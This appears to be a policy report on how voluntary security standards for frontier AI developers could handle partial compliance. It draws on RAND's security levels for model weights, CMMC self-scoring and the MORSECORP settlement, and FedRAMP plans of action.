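# Disclosing partial compliance with voluntary security standards for frontier AI developers

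## What partial compliance means and why a standard would allow it

A voluntary security standard is a published list of protective measures that an organisation chooses to adopt, often because customers or governments prefer to deal with organisations that have done so. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now have several such standards available to them. Each requirement in a standard is called a control. The definitions in *security controls*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include management and operational safeguards as well as technical ones, so a rule about who may enter a machine room is a control, just as a firewall is. An organisation is in partial compliance when it claims to take part in a standard but meets only some of its controls. Some standards forbid this, while others allow it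 if the organisation discloses the gap, on terms that vary considerably.

Suppose that a developer wants to join a standard with 100 controls and meets 96 of them. One of the four it misses requires multi-factor login for every account, which means that users need a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a hardware key. The software on an old training cluster cannot ask for a second proof, so forty accounts there fail the control, and the developer will not finish replacing the cluster until August. The other three controls require a shielded building, a staff-vetting programme and a kind of chip that no supplier yet sells. The developer can stay out of the standard, in which case outsiders learn about neither the 96 controls it meets nor the four it misses. It can falsely claim full compliance, which is easy where the standard relies on self-attestation, an organisation's own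 signed statement that it meets given controls, with no outside check. Or it can declare the gaps, if the standard has a process for doing so.

### Four ways to accept a shortfall

A waiver is a recorded decision, by whoever has the authority to grant it, that an organisation need not meet a control, either for a period or indefinitely. For the login control it might read:

Control 12 requires multi-factor login for every account. The security chief exempts 40 accounts on training cluster B because the software cannot request a second proof of identity, and the exemption has no end date.

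A thief with a stolen password can get into the accounts after the waiver just as before it, so the informative part of the entry is the name of whoever accepted the risk. In the US Defense Department's cybersecurity programme for its contractors, known as CMMC, the customer can accept the risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) allows the department to waive the programme's requirements for a whole procurement before it invites bids. The department then gives up protection for information in which it has a direct stake. By contrast, when a developer waives its own control, much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company.

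A compensating control is a different measure that the standard accepts in place of the required one because it should protect equally well. The definition in NIST's *compensating controls* asks for "equivalent or comparable protection". On paper:

> Control 12 is met by other means. The 40 accounts accept logins only from terminals in one locked room, and a guard checks the badge of everyone who enters.

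Whether the locked room offers comparable protection depends on the attacker. It stops a stranger who has bought a password online but does little against an employee who has a badge and has watched a colleague type their password. If an entry names the substitute measure but not the attacker it is meant to stop, readers can't judge whether the protection is comparable.

A plan of action is a list of unmet controls with an owner, steps and a closing date for each; US rules call it a plan of action and milestones. The vendor Exostar lists the fields that an entry needs in CMMC, and with those fields the login gap would look like this:

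> The head of infrastructure is responsible for Control 12. The plan is to move the 40 accounts to cluster C, then switch off cluster B. The start date is 1 March, the first 20 accounts are due to be moved by 31 May, and completion is due by 15 August. So far, 6 accounts are on cluster C, and the work is ongoing.

This entry is the most informative because a reader can ask in June about the 20 accounts. But the plan adds no protection in the meantime, and 34 accounts can still be opened with only a password.

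Conditional status is a temporary pass that lets an organisation take part while it closes the items on its plan of action:

> The developer's status is conditional from 1 March, with control 12 open. The status lapses on 28 August unless an assessor confirms that the developer has closed that item.

An assessor is an outside body that checks whether an organisation has the controls it claims to have. The dates in the example follow CMMC, where a conditional status expires if the contractor has not closed its plan within 180 days, under the section on such plans in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The closing check covers only the controls that the first assessment found unmet, so it would miss a control that the contractor met in March and stopped meeting in May. The department's purchasing rules partly cover this case, because under their *Definitions* a conditional status stops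 being current if the contractor's compliance has changed since the status date.

A standard can use several of these devices together. A plan of action pairs naturally with a conditional status, since the plan is the record and the status is the label outsiders see. Whether the gap has an end date matters most to outsiders. A plan has a closing date by definition, while a waiver or a compensating control may continue indefinitely unless someone reopens the decision.

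### RAND's security levels and the attackers behind them

How serious the login gap is depends on who might exploit it. The usual vocabulary for this comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights* deals with one asset: the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which encode what it can do. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and needs little more than the computing power to do so. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one. They sorted attackers into five operational capacities and defined a security level, SL1 to SL5, as the protection that a system needs against each. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report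 on protecting research know-how, reproduce the attacker definitions:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools and servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals, or an employee with access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, access |
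| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies and similar groups | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

The steps between security levels are uneven. The attacker's budget is a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4. RAND also words its claims more cautiously at higher levels. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, but for SL5 it asks only for a system that one could plausibly claim would thwart most top-priority operations. The leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind that SL4 addresses, but only a handful of top-priority ones.

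For each level RAND also describes a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures a system at that level would need. The benchmarks are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL1 and SL2. Multi-factor login is in the SL1 benchmark, so on a strict reading the developer with 40 old accounts falls short of SL1 and every level above it, whatever else it has built. RAND did not intend the benchmarks to be used that way. It calls them neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and says that a benchmark helps to distinguish an organisation that consistently falls short from one that reaches similar goals in a slightly different way. But anyone who turns the levels into a standard that firms can join has to decide how a single missing item affects a firm's claim, and the four devices are ways to settle that.

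RAND is firmer about substitution across categories of attack. Extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another, because different categories can offer independent routes to the weights. Excellent protection against malicious code does not stop a bribed employee, and a thief can get around an otherwise thorough system by finding one forgotten, poorly guarded copy of the weights. A compensating control therefore has to block the same route as the control it replaces. Total scores deserve distrust for the same reason. A score of 96 out of 100 reflects how much work the developer has done, but it is little evidence of whether a thief can get in.

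The upper levels are also difficult to reach quickly. SL4 moves critical protections from software to hardware and may require the developer to change how it sets up its data centres. SL5 adds a completely isolated network for weight storage, formal verification of key hardware (a mathematical proof that a component behaves as specified) and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. SL3 requires two independent security layers, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

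Money alone does not much shorten the time needed to reach the top security levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a purpose-built facility with one-way data links, which a developer cannot quickly add to a rented hall. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that chip makers need years to develop new security features. Vetting staff against foreign intelligence services requires a programme that most companies have never run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that might one day need the top levels to start planning now for buildings, personnel programmes and supply-chain checks.

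RAND generally advises finishing one level before investing in the next. It makes an exception for organisations that must climb several levels within a few years, since they may have to start on the slow measures of the higher levels while still completing the lower ones. A developer that does this will spend years in partial compliance with two or three levels at once, without being negligent. A 180-day deadline suits its 40 accounts but is useless for the shielded building, and a standard that offers nothing else pushes the developer towards seeking a waiver or staying out.

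### The case for and against

The main argument for allowing partial compliance is that more firms will join. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US compliance regimes in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched what an AI version might look like. They expect a voluntary regime tied to federal purchasing to lose developers if its requirements are too strict. They expect an industry-run certification scheme to have the opposite problem, with lenient requirements adopted to avoid driving firms away, and they rate such a scheme medium-low on both the security it would achieve and the likelihood that firms would comply. If firms could declare gaps in their compliance, a standard could keep a demanding control and still admit firms that cannot meet it yet.

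If that works, the standard's writers also benefit. They can include controls that no developer meets today, which gives chip makers and builders a target. Developers would also disclose gaps they would otherwise have kept internal or hidden behind a false claim, so someone outside the company could ask about them. These benefits are inferred from incentives. The AI regimes that Mitch and colleagues describe are illustrative, and their study did not test whether admitting firms with gaps raises membership or security.

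The paper sketches three regimes, all of which use corrective action plans as enforcement tools, where a body finds a failure and the firm has to fix it. Two of the three also use public disclosure of noncompliance as a penalty. That fits poorly with making disclosure a condition of entry, because a firm that expects punishment for a published gap has good reason not to look for one. To get honest declarations, a standard has to treat a gap that the firm reports itself more gently than one that an assessor uncovers.

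However, allowing partial compliance makes the label less meaningful. If a firm with one open item and a firm with sixty may both call themselves participants, a customer who sees only the label learns almost nothing, and the more careful firm gets no reward for its care. Separate labels for conditional and full status help, but only if firms disclose the number and kind of open items alongside the label.

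Waivers also tend to last, because renewing one takes only a signature, while ending it can mean replacing a whole cluster. After a few years, nobody may remember why the 40 accounts were exempt. Some lasting exceptions are legitimate, though. Coalfire Federal's *CFR 32 Digest* (2024) describes CMMC's "enduring exception" category, which covers equipment such as medical devices or test gear on which full compliance is not feasible. The contractor has to document each case in its security plan. That seems right for a machine that can never change, but it would be wrong for a control that is merely expensive, and a one-line entry can make the two cases look alike.

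The last objection is that disclosure helps attackers. Anyone who reads that cluster B accepts passwords alone knows where to start. RAND's SL4 benchmark has organisations designate details of their weight-security system as sensitive, so a developer that published its whole plan of action would break one control in order to report on another. How much an attacker would gain probably varies. An amateur with $1,000 would learn where to attack, but a team of 1,000 with years to spend would likely find the weakness anyway. Already at SL3, RAND tells defenders to assume that the attacker may know the system better than the people who built it. The objection is a strong reason not to publish the location of a weakness, but a much weaker reason not to publish that a control is unmet and when it will be met.

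These arguments do not apply equally at every level. The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, most of which are ordinary good practice, so a long-running gap at those levels is hard to excuse. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Whether a developer has implemented every measure at these higher levels is therefore weaker evidence of how secure it is. Years of partial compliance are also close to unavoidable there. A standard that allows the same exceptions for a login rule as for a shielded building is too lenient on the login rule, too strict on the building, or both.

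### Who reads the disclosure

Considering who receives a disclosure eases much of the disagreement over secrecy. The public, including journalists and competitors, can compare developers and embarrass those that lag behind, but it can verify little, and attackers can read anything published. The public disclosure of the login gap might therefore be a single line giving the developer's status, the number of open items and the date the last one is due to close.

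A partner is an organisation that depends on the developer's security, such as another developer, a cloud host, an outside evaluator, a customer or a government. A named partner can sign a confidentiality agreement and ask whether its data ever reaches cluster B and what protects the 40 accounts until August. It can also stop working with the developer. But it usually sees only what the developer chooses to show.

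A supervising body, whether a regulator or the organisation that runs the standard, can demand the full plan and its supporting evidence, and can compare gaps across developers. CMMC works partly in this way. When an outside or government team assesses a contractor, the findings go to the contractor and the Defense Department, while the certificate the contractor can show others records only a status. This keeps the details from attackers, but everyone else has to rely on the supervising body to review the files well and act on them.

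So a standard can have honest declarations on file and still leave a partner unsure how secure a developer is. Any arrangement that lets organisations take part with gaps therefore raises two questions. The first is whether a partner can judge a developer's security from what the developer discloses to it. The second is how anyone can check self-attested disclosures at each tier, since a screenshot may be enough to verify a login rule, while verifying a defence against a state's best operators may take months of hostile testing.

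## US defence contractors: self-scores, conditional status and plans of action

US defence contractors have scored their own security on a 110-point scale since November 2020, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*, a law firm's guide. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) has since added conditional passes and dated plans of action to that scale. The CMMC rule, part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, specifies which controls a contractor may leave unmet and for how long. Unlike a voluntary AI standard, CMMC is mandatory for firms that want the contracts it covers.

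### Levels and assessors

A contractor's level depends on the information it handles. Level 1 is for federal contract information, non-public material that a firm receives or produces under a government contract. Level 2 is for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, such as the engineering drawings for a military part. The 110 controls at Level 2 come from NIST SP 800-171, which covers protecting such information outside government systems. Level 3 adds 24 controls for the department's most critical programmes and technologies.

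| Status | Controls | Who assesses | How often | Can controls stay open on a plan of action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 | The contractor | Every year | No |
| Level 2 (self) | 110 | The contractor | Every three years | Some, for 180 days |
| Level 2 (outside assessor) | The same 110 | An approved private firm | Every three years | Some, for 180 days |
| Level 3 | 24 more | A Defense Department team | Every three years | Some, for 180 days |

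Level 2 can be self-assessed or assessed by an outsider, with the same controls and scoring. The department's programme managers choose which version a contract requires, and the department learns more from an outside assessment. A self-assessed contractor must enter its total score, the scope of the assessment and the status of any plan of action in the department's supplier database, but it need not say which controls it missed. An outside assessor reports a result for every objective under every control, and files a list of the evidence with a hash of each document, a short string computed from the file that would no longer match if someone altered it. A self-assessed contractor also carries out the closing check on its own plan of action, so an outsider may never examine the controls it missed.

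Every version also requires an affirmation, in which a senior official responsible for the firm's compliance gives their name and title and attests that the firm has implemented the controls its status requires and will maintain them. The official does this after each assessment and once a year after that. At Level 2, a named person therefore vouches for a score that may be almost three years old, though the affirmation is only as reliable as the checks the official makes beforehand. The department can send its own assessors to any contractor, and their result overrides the one on file.

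### The phases of 2025 and 2026

The rule schedules four phases, each starting a year after the last. Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025 and required contractors to assess themselves at Level 1 or Level 2 to win the contracts it covers. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors for Level 2 on 10 November 2026. On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, the department argued that compliance costs were forcing innovative companies out of defence work.

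MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports one example of the cost from a congressional hearing on 18 November. SmartCert, a five-person company, received a quote of just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any fixes needed to pass. That figure overstates the cost of the assessment itself because it includes work on controls that the government requires with or without an assessor.

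A memo of 3 September told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment from contracts and keep self-assessment. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* stresses that contractors must still implement the 110 controls, because a separate contract clause requires it. To check whether they have done so, the department now relies on contractors' own scores and government assessments of selected firms.

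It is not clear what will replace Phase 2. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, received more than 1,100 responses to a request for comments, and over half supported the pause. She wants a more dynamic framework that relies less on assessments at a single point in time, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). A task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026), but the pause was still in force at the November hearing.

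The pause also gives some evidence of whether anyone wants outside assessment when the government does not require it. Redspin, a company that carries out CMMC assessments, surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had Level 2 certification from a third party. Among prime contractors, which deal with the government directly and hire the subcontractors, 23.3% said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors and 39.5% had not decided. Redspin has a commercial interest in these results, and many respondents had probably spent much of the money for certification before July. Still, some prime contractors appear to be asking their subcontractors for more assurance than the government does.

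### How a contractor calculates its score

At Level 2, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each control it has not met. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* lists the deduction for each control, which is five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of controlled information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. A plan to fix an unmet control earns no points until the work is complete.

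A count of the list gives 42 controls worth five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. For multi-factor login and encryption, the deduction varies. A contractor loses five points for each that is missing entirely, but only three if it requires multi-factor login just for remote and privileged users, or encrypts data with a product that lacks federal validation. The remaining control, a written system security plan, has no point value because nobody can complete an assessment without one. The maximum deductions total 313 points, so the lowest possible score is −203.

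To get conditional status a contractor has to satisfy three conditions:

- Its score is at least 88, which is 80% of 110.
- Every open control is worth one point, except that unvalidated encryption may stay open at three.
- The open controls do not include the security plan or any of five named one-point controls. Those five cover connections to outside systems, information the firm makes public, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access and the management of physical access.

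A contractor that meets these conditions but does not close its plan of action within 180 days cannot win new contracts that require the status until it earns that status again.

The five named controls are the only Level 1 controls that carry a single point at Level 2. The points condition already excludes the others, so no Level 1 control can stay open at Level 2. Every firm must therefore meet these basic measures in full, and the rule tolerates gaps only in controls beyond Level 1. Of the 110 controls, 47 can appear on a plan of action for conditional status.

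Level 3 works in a similar way, but each of its 24 controls is worth one point. A contractor has to meet at least 20 of them, including seven that the rule names, one of which requires a security operations centre that runs day and night. It must also close every open Level 2 item before the Level 3 assessment begins, so it cannot hold conditional status at both levels at once. A developer moving quickly up RAND's security levels would need to do so.

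The table below shows how the score and the conditions interact. Each firm is missing only what is listed, and the one-point controls in the first and last rows exclude the five that cannot be left open.

| What the firm is missing | Score | Can it get conditional status? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten one-point controls | 100 | Yes |
| Multi-factor login for all users | 105 | No |
| Multi-factor login for ordinary users only | 107 | No |
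| Federal validation of the encryption it uses | 107 | Yes |
| Escorts for visitors | 109 | No |
| Twenty-two one-point controls | 88 | Yes |

The firm at 105 has one gap and the firm at 100 has ten, but only the firm at 100 can get conditional status. This is because a missing second login factor can let a thief with a stolen password into the network, while each of the ten smaller gaps should have a limited effect. Two other firms both score 107, but only one of them can get conditional status. The total score therefore mainly limits the number of small gaps, and the other two conditions exclude firms with serious ones.

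Eligibility for conditional status does not rank firms by security either. A firm that lacks only visitor escorts is probably harder to steal data from than one with 22 open controls, yet the rule refuses the first and may accept the second. Refusing the first is reasonable because escorting visitors is cheap and basic, so there is little excuse for not doing it, but the refusal does not mean the firm's data is at greater risk. A partner who wants to know how exposed its data is needs the names of the open controls, which neither the score nor the status provides.

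### Gaps that do not affect the score

Contractors lose no points for some gaps, because the rule requires assessors to mark the control as met. One kind is a temporary deficiency, a problem that arises after the contractor has implemented a control and for which a fix exists or is on the way. The rule's example is encryption software that needs a security patch but loses its federal validation once patched. The contractor records the problem in an operational plan of action, which is separate from the plan behind a conditional status. An operational plan must show reviews and progress but needs no completion date, and the rule sets no limit on how long a temporary deficiency may last.

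Enduring exceptions, such as test gear that cannot fully comply, also count as met if the security plan describes them and any measures that reduce the risk. The contractor does not need a plan to fix them. The third route is a compensating control: if the department's chief information officer has ruled that an alternative measure is equally effective, the control it replaces counts as met for as long as the environment stays the same. Of the three routes, only this one requires agreement from someone other than the contractor and its assessor.

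These categories can matter more than the scoring. Suppose that the developer with 40 accounts on an old cluster were a defence contractor. If the accounts are part of an unfinished rollout, the login control is unmet, and the developer loses at least three points and cannot get conditional status. If they are a temporary deficiency, it loses no points and can report 110. The definition of a temporary deficiency excludes controls that a firm is still implementing for the first time, but it makes an exception for specific issues that turn up during a rollout on "a very limited subset of equipment". An outside assessor could reasonably classify the accounts either way. In a self-assessment, the developer decides, and it has a strong reason to call them a temporary deficiency.

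A conditional status therefore shows only the gaps that a firm has classified as unmet. A partner reading a score of 110 cannot tell whether every control is in place everywhere or the security plan contains a dozen exceptions. To find out, the partner would have to ask for the list of temporary deficiencies and enduring exceptions as well as the plan of action.

The score also covers only the systems that the contractor specifies before the assessment, and systems that cannot handle controlled information are excluded. At Level 2, equipment such as industrial controllers and test gear is in scope, but the assessor only reviews what the security plan says about it. Limiting the scope makes sense for a manufacturer that keeps sensitive drawings on one separate network, because the firm then does not have to secure every office printer to the same standard. It would work less well for model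 weights if the list of systems were incomplete. The forgotten copy of the weights in RAND's example would probably be left off the list for the same reason that it was unprotected.

### MORSECORP's score

MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, two months after the scoring requirement began. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure in the department's system until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government served it with a subpoena about its security. The company admitted these facts in a March 2025 settlement and agreed to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice press release *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*.

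The two scores are 246 points apart. A firm at 104 has lost six points, perhaps on six minor controls, while a firm at −142 has lost 252 and, with the weights given above, must have failed at least 56 of the 110 controls. MORSECORP admitted that the controls it had not fully implemented included some whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of the network, which is how the scoring rule describes its five-point controls. An error of this size cannot come from a few close calls about how to read a requirement. However, the press release does not explain how the company arrived at 104 or whether its security got worse between the two dates.

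MORSECORP also admitted that from January 2018 to September 2022 it used another firm to host its email without ensuring that the host met security requirements equivalent to a baseline in FedRAMP, the federal scheme for cloud services. It further admitted that until January 2021 it lacked a consolidated security plan for each of its systems. Under the current rule, nobody can complete an assessment without such a plan.

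Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, began the case by suing the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2025). The government issued its subpoena about two months later.

The MORSECORP case shows how far off a self-score can be, but it is weak evidence of how far off self-scores usually are. It came to light because an insider sued, and cases that reach a settlement are likely to involve large errors and good evidence that the company knew. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts it as the ninth settlement under a cybersecurity fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and the third to focus on knowing failure to implement NIST controls. Nine settlements are consistent with either mostly honest scores or many false ones that nobody has reported.

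Assessors would have to rescore a random sample of self-assessed contractors and record the differences control by control to find the error rate. Phase 2 would have produced similar data, because many contractors would have had both a self-score and an outside assessor's score, but its suspension delays that comparison. The government-led assessments that continue could provide some of this data, but their results will not represent other contractors if the department selects firms because they are important or under suspicion.

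### From a false score to a false claim

The False Claims Act prohibits false claims for US government money, so a false score creates liability through the contractor's invoices. The contract requires the contractor to implement the 110 controls, and payment depends partly on compliance. If the contractor requests payment knowing that it has not complied, the government can treat the invoice as a false claim. *Government Contractor Settles FCA Case Over Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Violations* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) explains that MORSECORP's payments were conditional in this way. The title is a little misleading, because CMMC's first phase began only in November 2025 and the company's duties at the time came from earlier contract terms.

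The disputed invoices ran from January 2018 to February 2023, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The period began three years before MORSECORP reported any score, so the government's case did not depend on the score alone. The government alleged that the company had charged for work under contracts whose security terms it knew it was not meeting, and the score of 104 was another false statement about the same failure. The company admitted the facts about its scores and controls, but the case was settled, so no court decided whether its claims for payment were fraudulent.

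This kind of case depends heavily on what a company knew and when. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. Even if the score of 104 began as an honest mistake, the company could not have gone on believing it after a consultant reported a score of −142 in July 2022. Liability of this kind gives contractors a reason to act on a poor assessment, but it may also discourage them from commissioning one. The annual affirmation partly counteracts this, because the official who signs it has a personal reason to find out whether the statement is true.

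The Act also gives employees a financial reason to report a false score. According to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, the firm that represented Berich, a private person who knows of fraud against the government can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and receive between 15% and 30% of what it recovers if the case succeeds. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5% of the recovery. An employee such as the head of security knows which controls work on an ordinary day, whereas an outside assessor sees the company for a few weeks and mostly sees what it has prepared.

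Contractors still submit self-scores regardless of CMMC Phase 2, and Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements, Launches 60-Day Reform* warns them that the Justice Department continues to use the False Claims Act against alleged failures to meet the underlying security clauses.

### Incentives that depend on a government contract

Contractors are under pressure to score themselves honestly mostly because the government is paying them. The False Claims Act does not apply to a developer that overstates its security to an industry body, because the developer has not claimed any public money. Without a government recovery there is no whistleblower's share, so an employee who reports a false attestation takes the risk for no reward. The department decides who can bid, so a contractor can lose business when its status expires, while a firm that leaves a voluntary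 scheme may lose only a label. The department's right to send in its own assessors also comes from its purchasing rules.

A frontier developer's voluntary attestation would matter under the Act if a federal contract made payment depend on the controls it describes. Selling to the US government would not automatically bring the attestation under the Act. Mitch and colleagues sketch a regime tied to federal purchasing, which would cover only developers that choose to sell to the government. A developer with enough commercial revenue could decline to do so.

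A voluntary scheme could still copy much of CMMC in its membership agreement. It could require a named senior official to sign every year, make conditional status expire on a fixed date, and have members keep hashed evidence for six years, as the rule does for outside assessments. It could also reserve the right to inspect members and overrule their scores. Because MORSECORP took eleven months to correct a score it knew was wrong, the agreement could also set a deadline, in days, for such corrections.

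Partners can supply some of the missing penalty by writing the attested controls into their contracts. A false attestation would then be a breach, and a cloud host or a customer could end the contract or sue for damages. But the partner would first have to discover that the attestation was false, and the developer's security staff would have much less reason than Berich had to report it, unless the scheme or the contract rewards people who do.

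## Federal cloud and software suppliers: one disclosure read by many buyers

Before a US agency relies on a cloud service, it can read a list of the provider's known security gaps, based on an outside assessor's findings. An agency buying ordinary software used to receive a signed form instead, but since January 2026 each agency has decided for itself what to ask for. The government set up both schemes so that the many agencies buying from the same supplier would not each have to investigate it from scratch.

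The cloud scheme is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which dates from 2011. In June 2026 it published rules that replace much of its older process, called Rev5. Most of FedRAMP's record comes from Rev5, and the new rules do not become mandatory for existing certifications until 1 January 2027.

### The security package

Under Rev5, a provider assembles a security package for agencies to read. It includes a plan describing how the provider meets each control, an assessor's report on whether it does, and a plan of action for the gaps. Under FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025), an assessor examines the service before its first authorisation and again every year. The provider chooses the assessor, usually from a list of firms that FedRAMP recognises. If the provider runs its own vulnerability scans, the assessor has to watch or find another way to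 verify the results.

FedRAMP's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)* requires the provider's plan to list every risk in the assessor's report as a separate item, so the provider cannot leave out a gap that the assessor has found. The provider then uploads an updated plan every month. These updates can be less complete than the first plan, because the provider only has to add findings from routine scans once they are overdue. To see newer findings, an agency needs an agreement that entitles it to the raw scan files.

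A provider has 30 days from discovery to fix a critical or high risk, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. FedRAMP will not list a service as certified while a high risk remains open. For findings that the provider disputes or cannot fix in time, the plan has four special entries:

| Entry | What the provider claims | Who has to agree | How the plan treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
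| Risk adjustment | Other safeguards make the weakness less dangerous than the scanner's rating | The assessor or the agency | Open, at a lower rating |
| False positive | The weakness does not exist | The assessor or the agency | Closed |
| Operational requirement | A fix would break the system, or the vendor will not supply one | The assessor or the agency, and never for a high risk | Open, with periodic reassessment |
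| Vendor dependency | The vendor has not released a fix yet | Nobody | Open, with a monthly check on the vendor |

The first three are deviation requests. A risk adjustment depends on compensating controls or similar safeguards, and an operational requirement is effectively a waiver. A CMMC assessor marks an enduring exception as a met control, but FedRAMP keeps an approved operational requirement on the list of open risks, so an agency reading the plan can see that the weakness remains and consider whether it matters for its own data.

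Suppose the developer with 40 password-only accounts sold a cloud service that ran on cluster B. If the assessor rated the gap high, no agency could accept it as an operational requirement, even though the software cannot require a second proof of identity. The locked room might lower the risk to moderate, which would give the developer 90 days to close the gap. But its plan runs from 1 March to 15 August, so if the 90 days started on 1 March, the item would be overdue from 30 May.

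A delay might have no consequences. FedRAMP suggests that an agency demand an explanation once ten moderate-risk items are more than 90 days old, and a formal corrective plan once ten are more than 120 days old. For high-risk items, the suggested number is five. After that, an agency can suspend or revoke its authorisation. However, agencies choose their own triggers, and a single late item would not meet the suggested ones. Agencies would see the delay in the monthly plan, but one of them would have to choose to press the provider about it.

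### Relying on another agency's authorisation

FedRAMP leaves the final decision to each agency, where an official must authorise the use of the service in that agency's own systems. Under the playbook, the first agency to authorise a service has no duty to monitor it for later agencies. Later agencies reuse the security package and the assessor's work, but they are supposed to judge the risk themselves.

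An agency files a request to read a package in FedRAMP's shared repository. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* describes 60-day access for agency staff and their contractors. Providers of services in the highest-risk category have always kept their own packages. By August 2027, providers are due to move their packages to trust centres, which are online services that the provider controls and that agencies' software can query directly. FedRAMP expects the move to get data to agencies faster. FedRAMP also lets a provider refuse access to an agency it does not want as a customer, as long as the provider tells FedRAMP.

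Under the playbook, agencies that use the same service monitor it as a group. Some groups let a few members vote on deviation requests for everyone, and FedRAMP recommends at least two voters. Others circulate each request and treat it as approved if nobody objects within a set period, for which the recommendation is two weeks. Both methods avoid a lot of duplicate reading. But an agency that keeps only public brochures on a service could approve a weakness that exposes another agency's health records, and a lack of objections doesn't show that anyone read the request.

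The 2026 rules push agencies further towards reuse. Under the agency-use rules of FedRAMP (2026), an agency may not demand security information beyond what FedRAMP requires unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. FedRAMP bases this restriction on what it calls a presumption of adequacy. Agencies may still ask questions about the package, so a careful buyer could ask whether its data reaches cluster B, but it would need high-level approval to ask for a test report that the package does not contain. Providers get fewer questionnaires, but agencies rely more on FedRAMP to require the right information.

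It is harder to establish whether agencies rely on each other's work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed 24 agencies and found that FedRAMP authorisations had risen by 137% between 2017 and 2019. Yet 15 of the 24 told GAO that they did not always use the programme, and the four agencies GAO studied closely had not fully carried out key parts of the authorisation process. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) reports that authorisations rose by about a further 60% by April 2023, and that some agencies were still using services FedRAMP had not authorised. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, had still not fully acted on GAO's advice to monitor such use.

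These figures show that agencies issue more authorisations than they used to, but not whether anyone at the second or tenth agency opens the plan of action before signing. The four case studies provide the closest evidence on that question, and their results are discouraging, although they are several years old and cover few agencies. Outsiders now have less information because FedRAMP's public Marketplace, its catalogue of services, stopped showing reuse figures in 2026, according to FedRAMP's change log. The same update added a label for services in remediation and a marker for those under a corrective action plan, so the public can at least see when a service has problems.

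### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP had authorised fewer than 350 services in its first ten years or so. In March 2025 it announced 20x, a redesign meant to be faster and to replace yearly reports with evidence that providers collect continuously. Its core is a set of Key Security Indicators, which describe security outcomes that a provider should be able to demonstrate, with automated tests where possible. For the login control, such a test might query the account system and list every account without a second factor. An agency could then watch the number of these accounts fall from 40 to 34 to 20 instead of waiting for someone to update the plan.

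The first pilot ran from April to September 2025 and covered low-impact services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* counts 26 complete submissions, of which FedRAMP reviewed 13 before the phase ended. A government shutdown then delayed the rest. In August, FedRAMP (2025) had noted that 26 was more than its former authorisation board had processed in its last four years. The comparison favours the pilot because it sets applications received against applications processed, but it shows that providers wanted another route.

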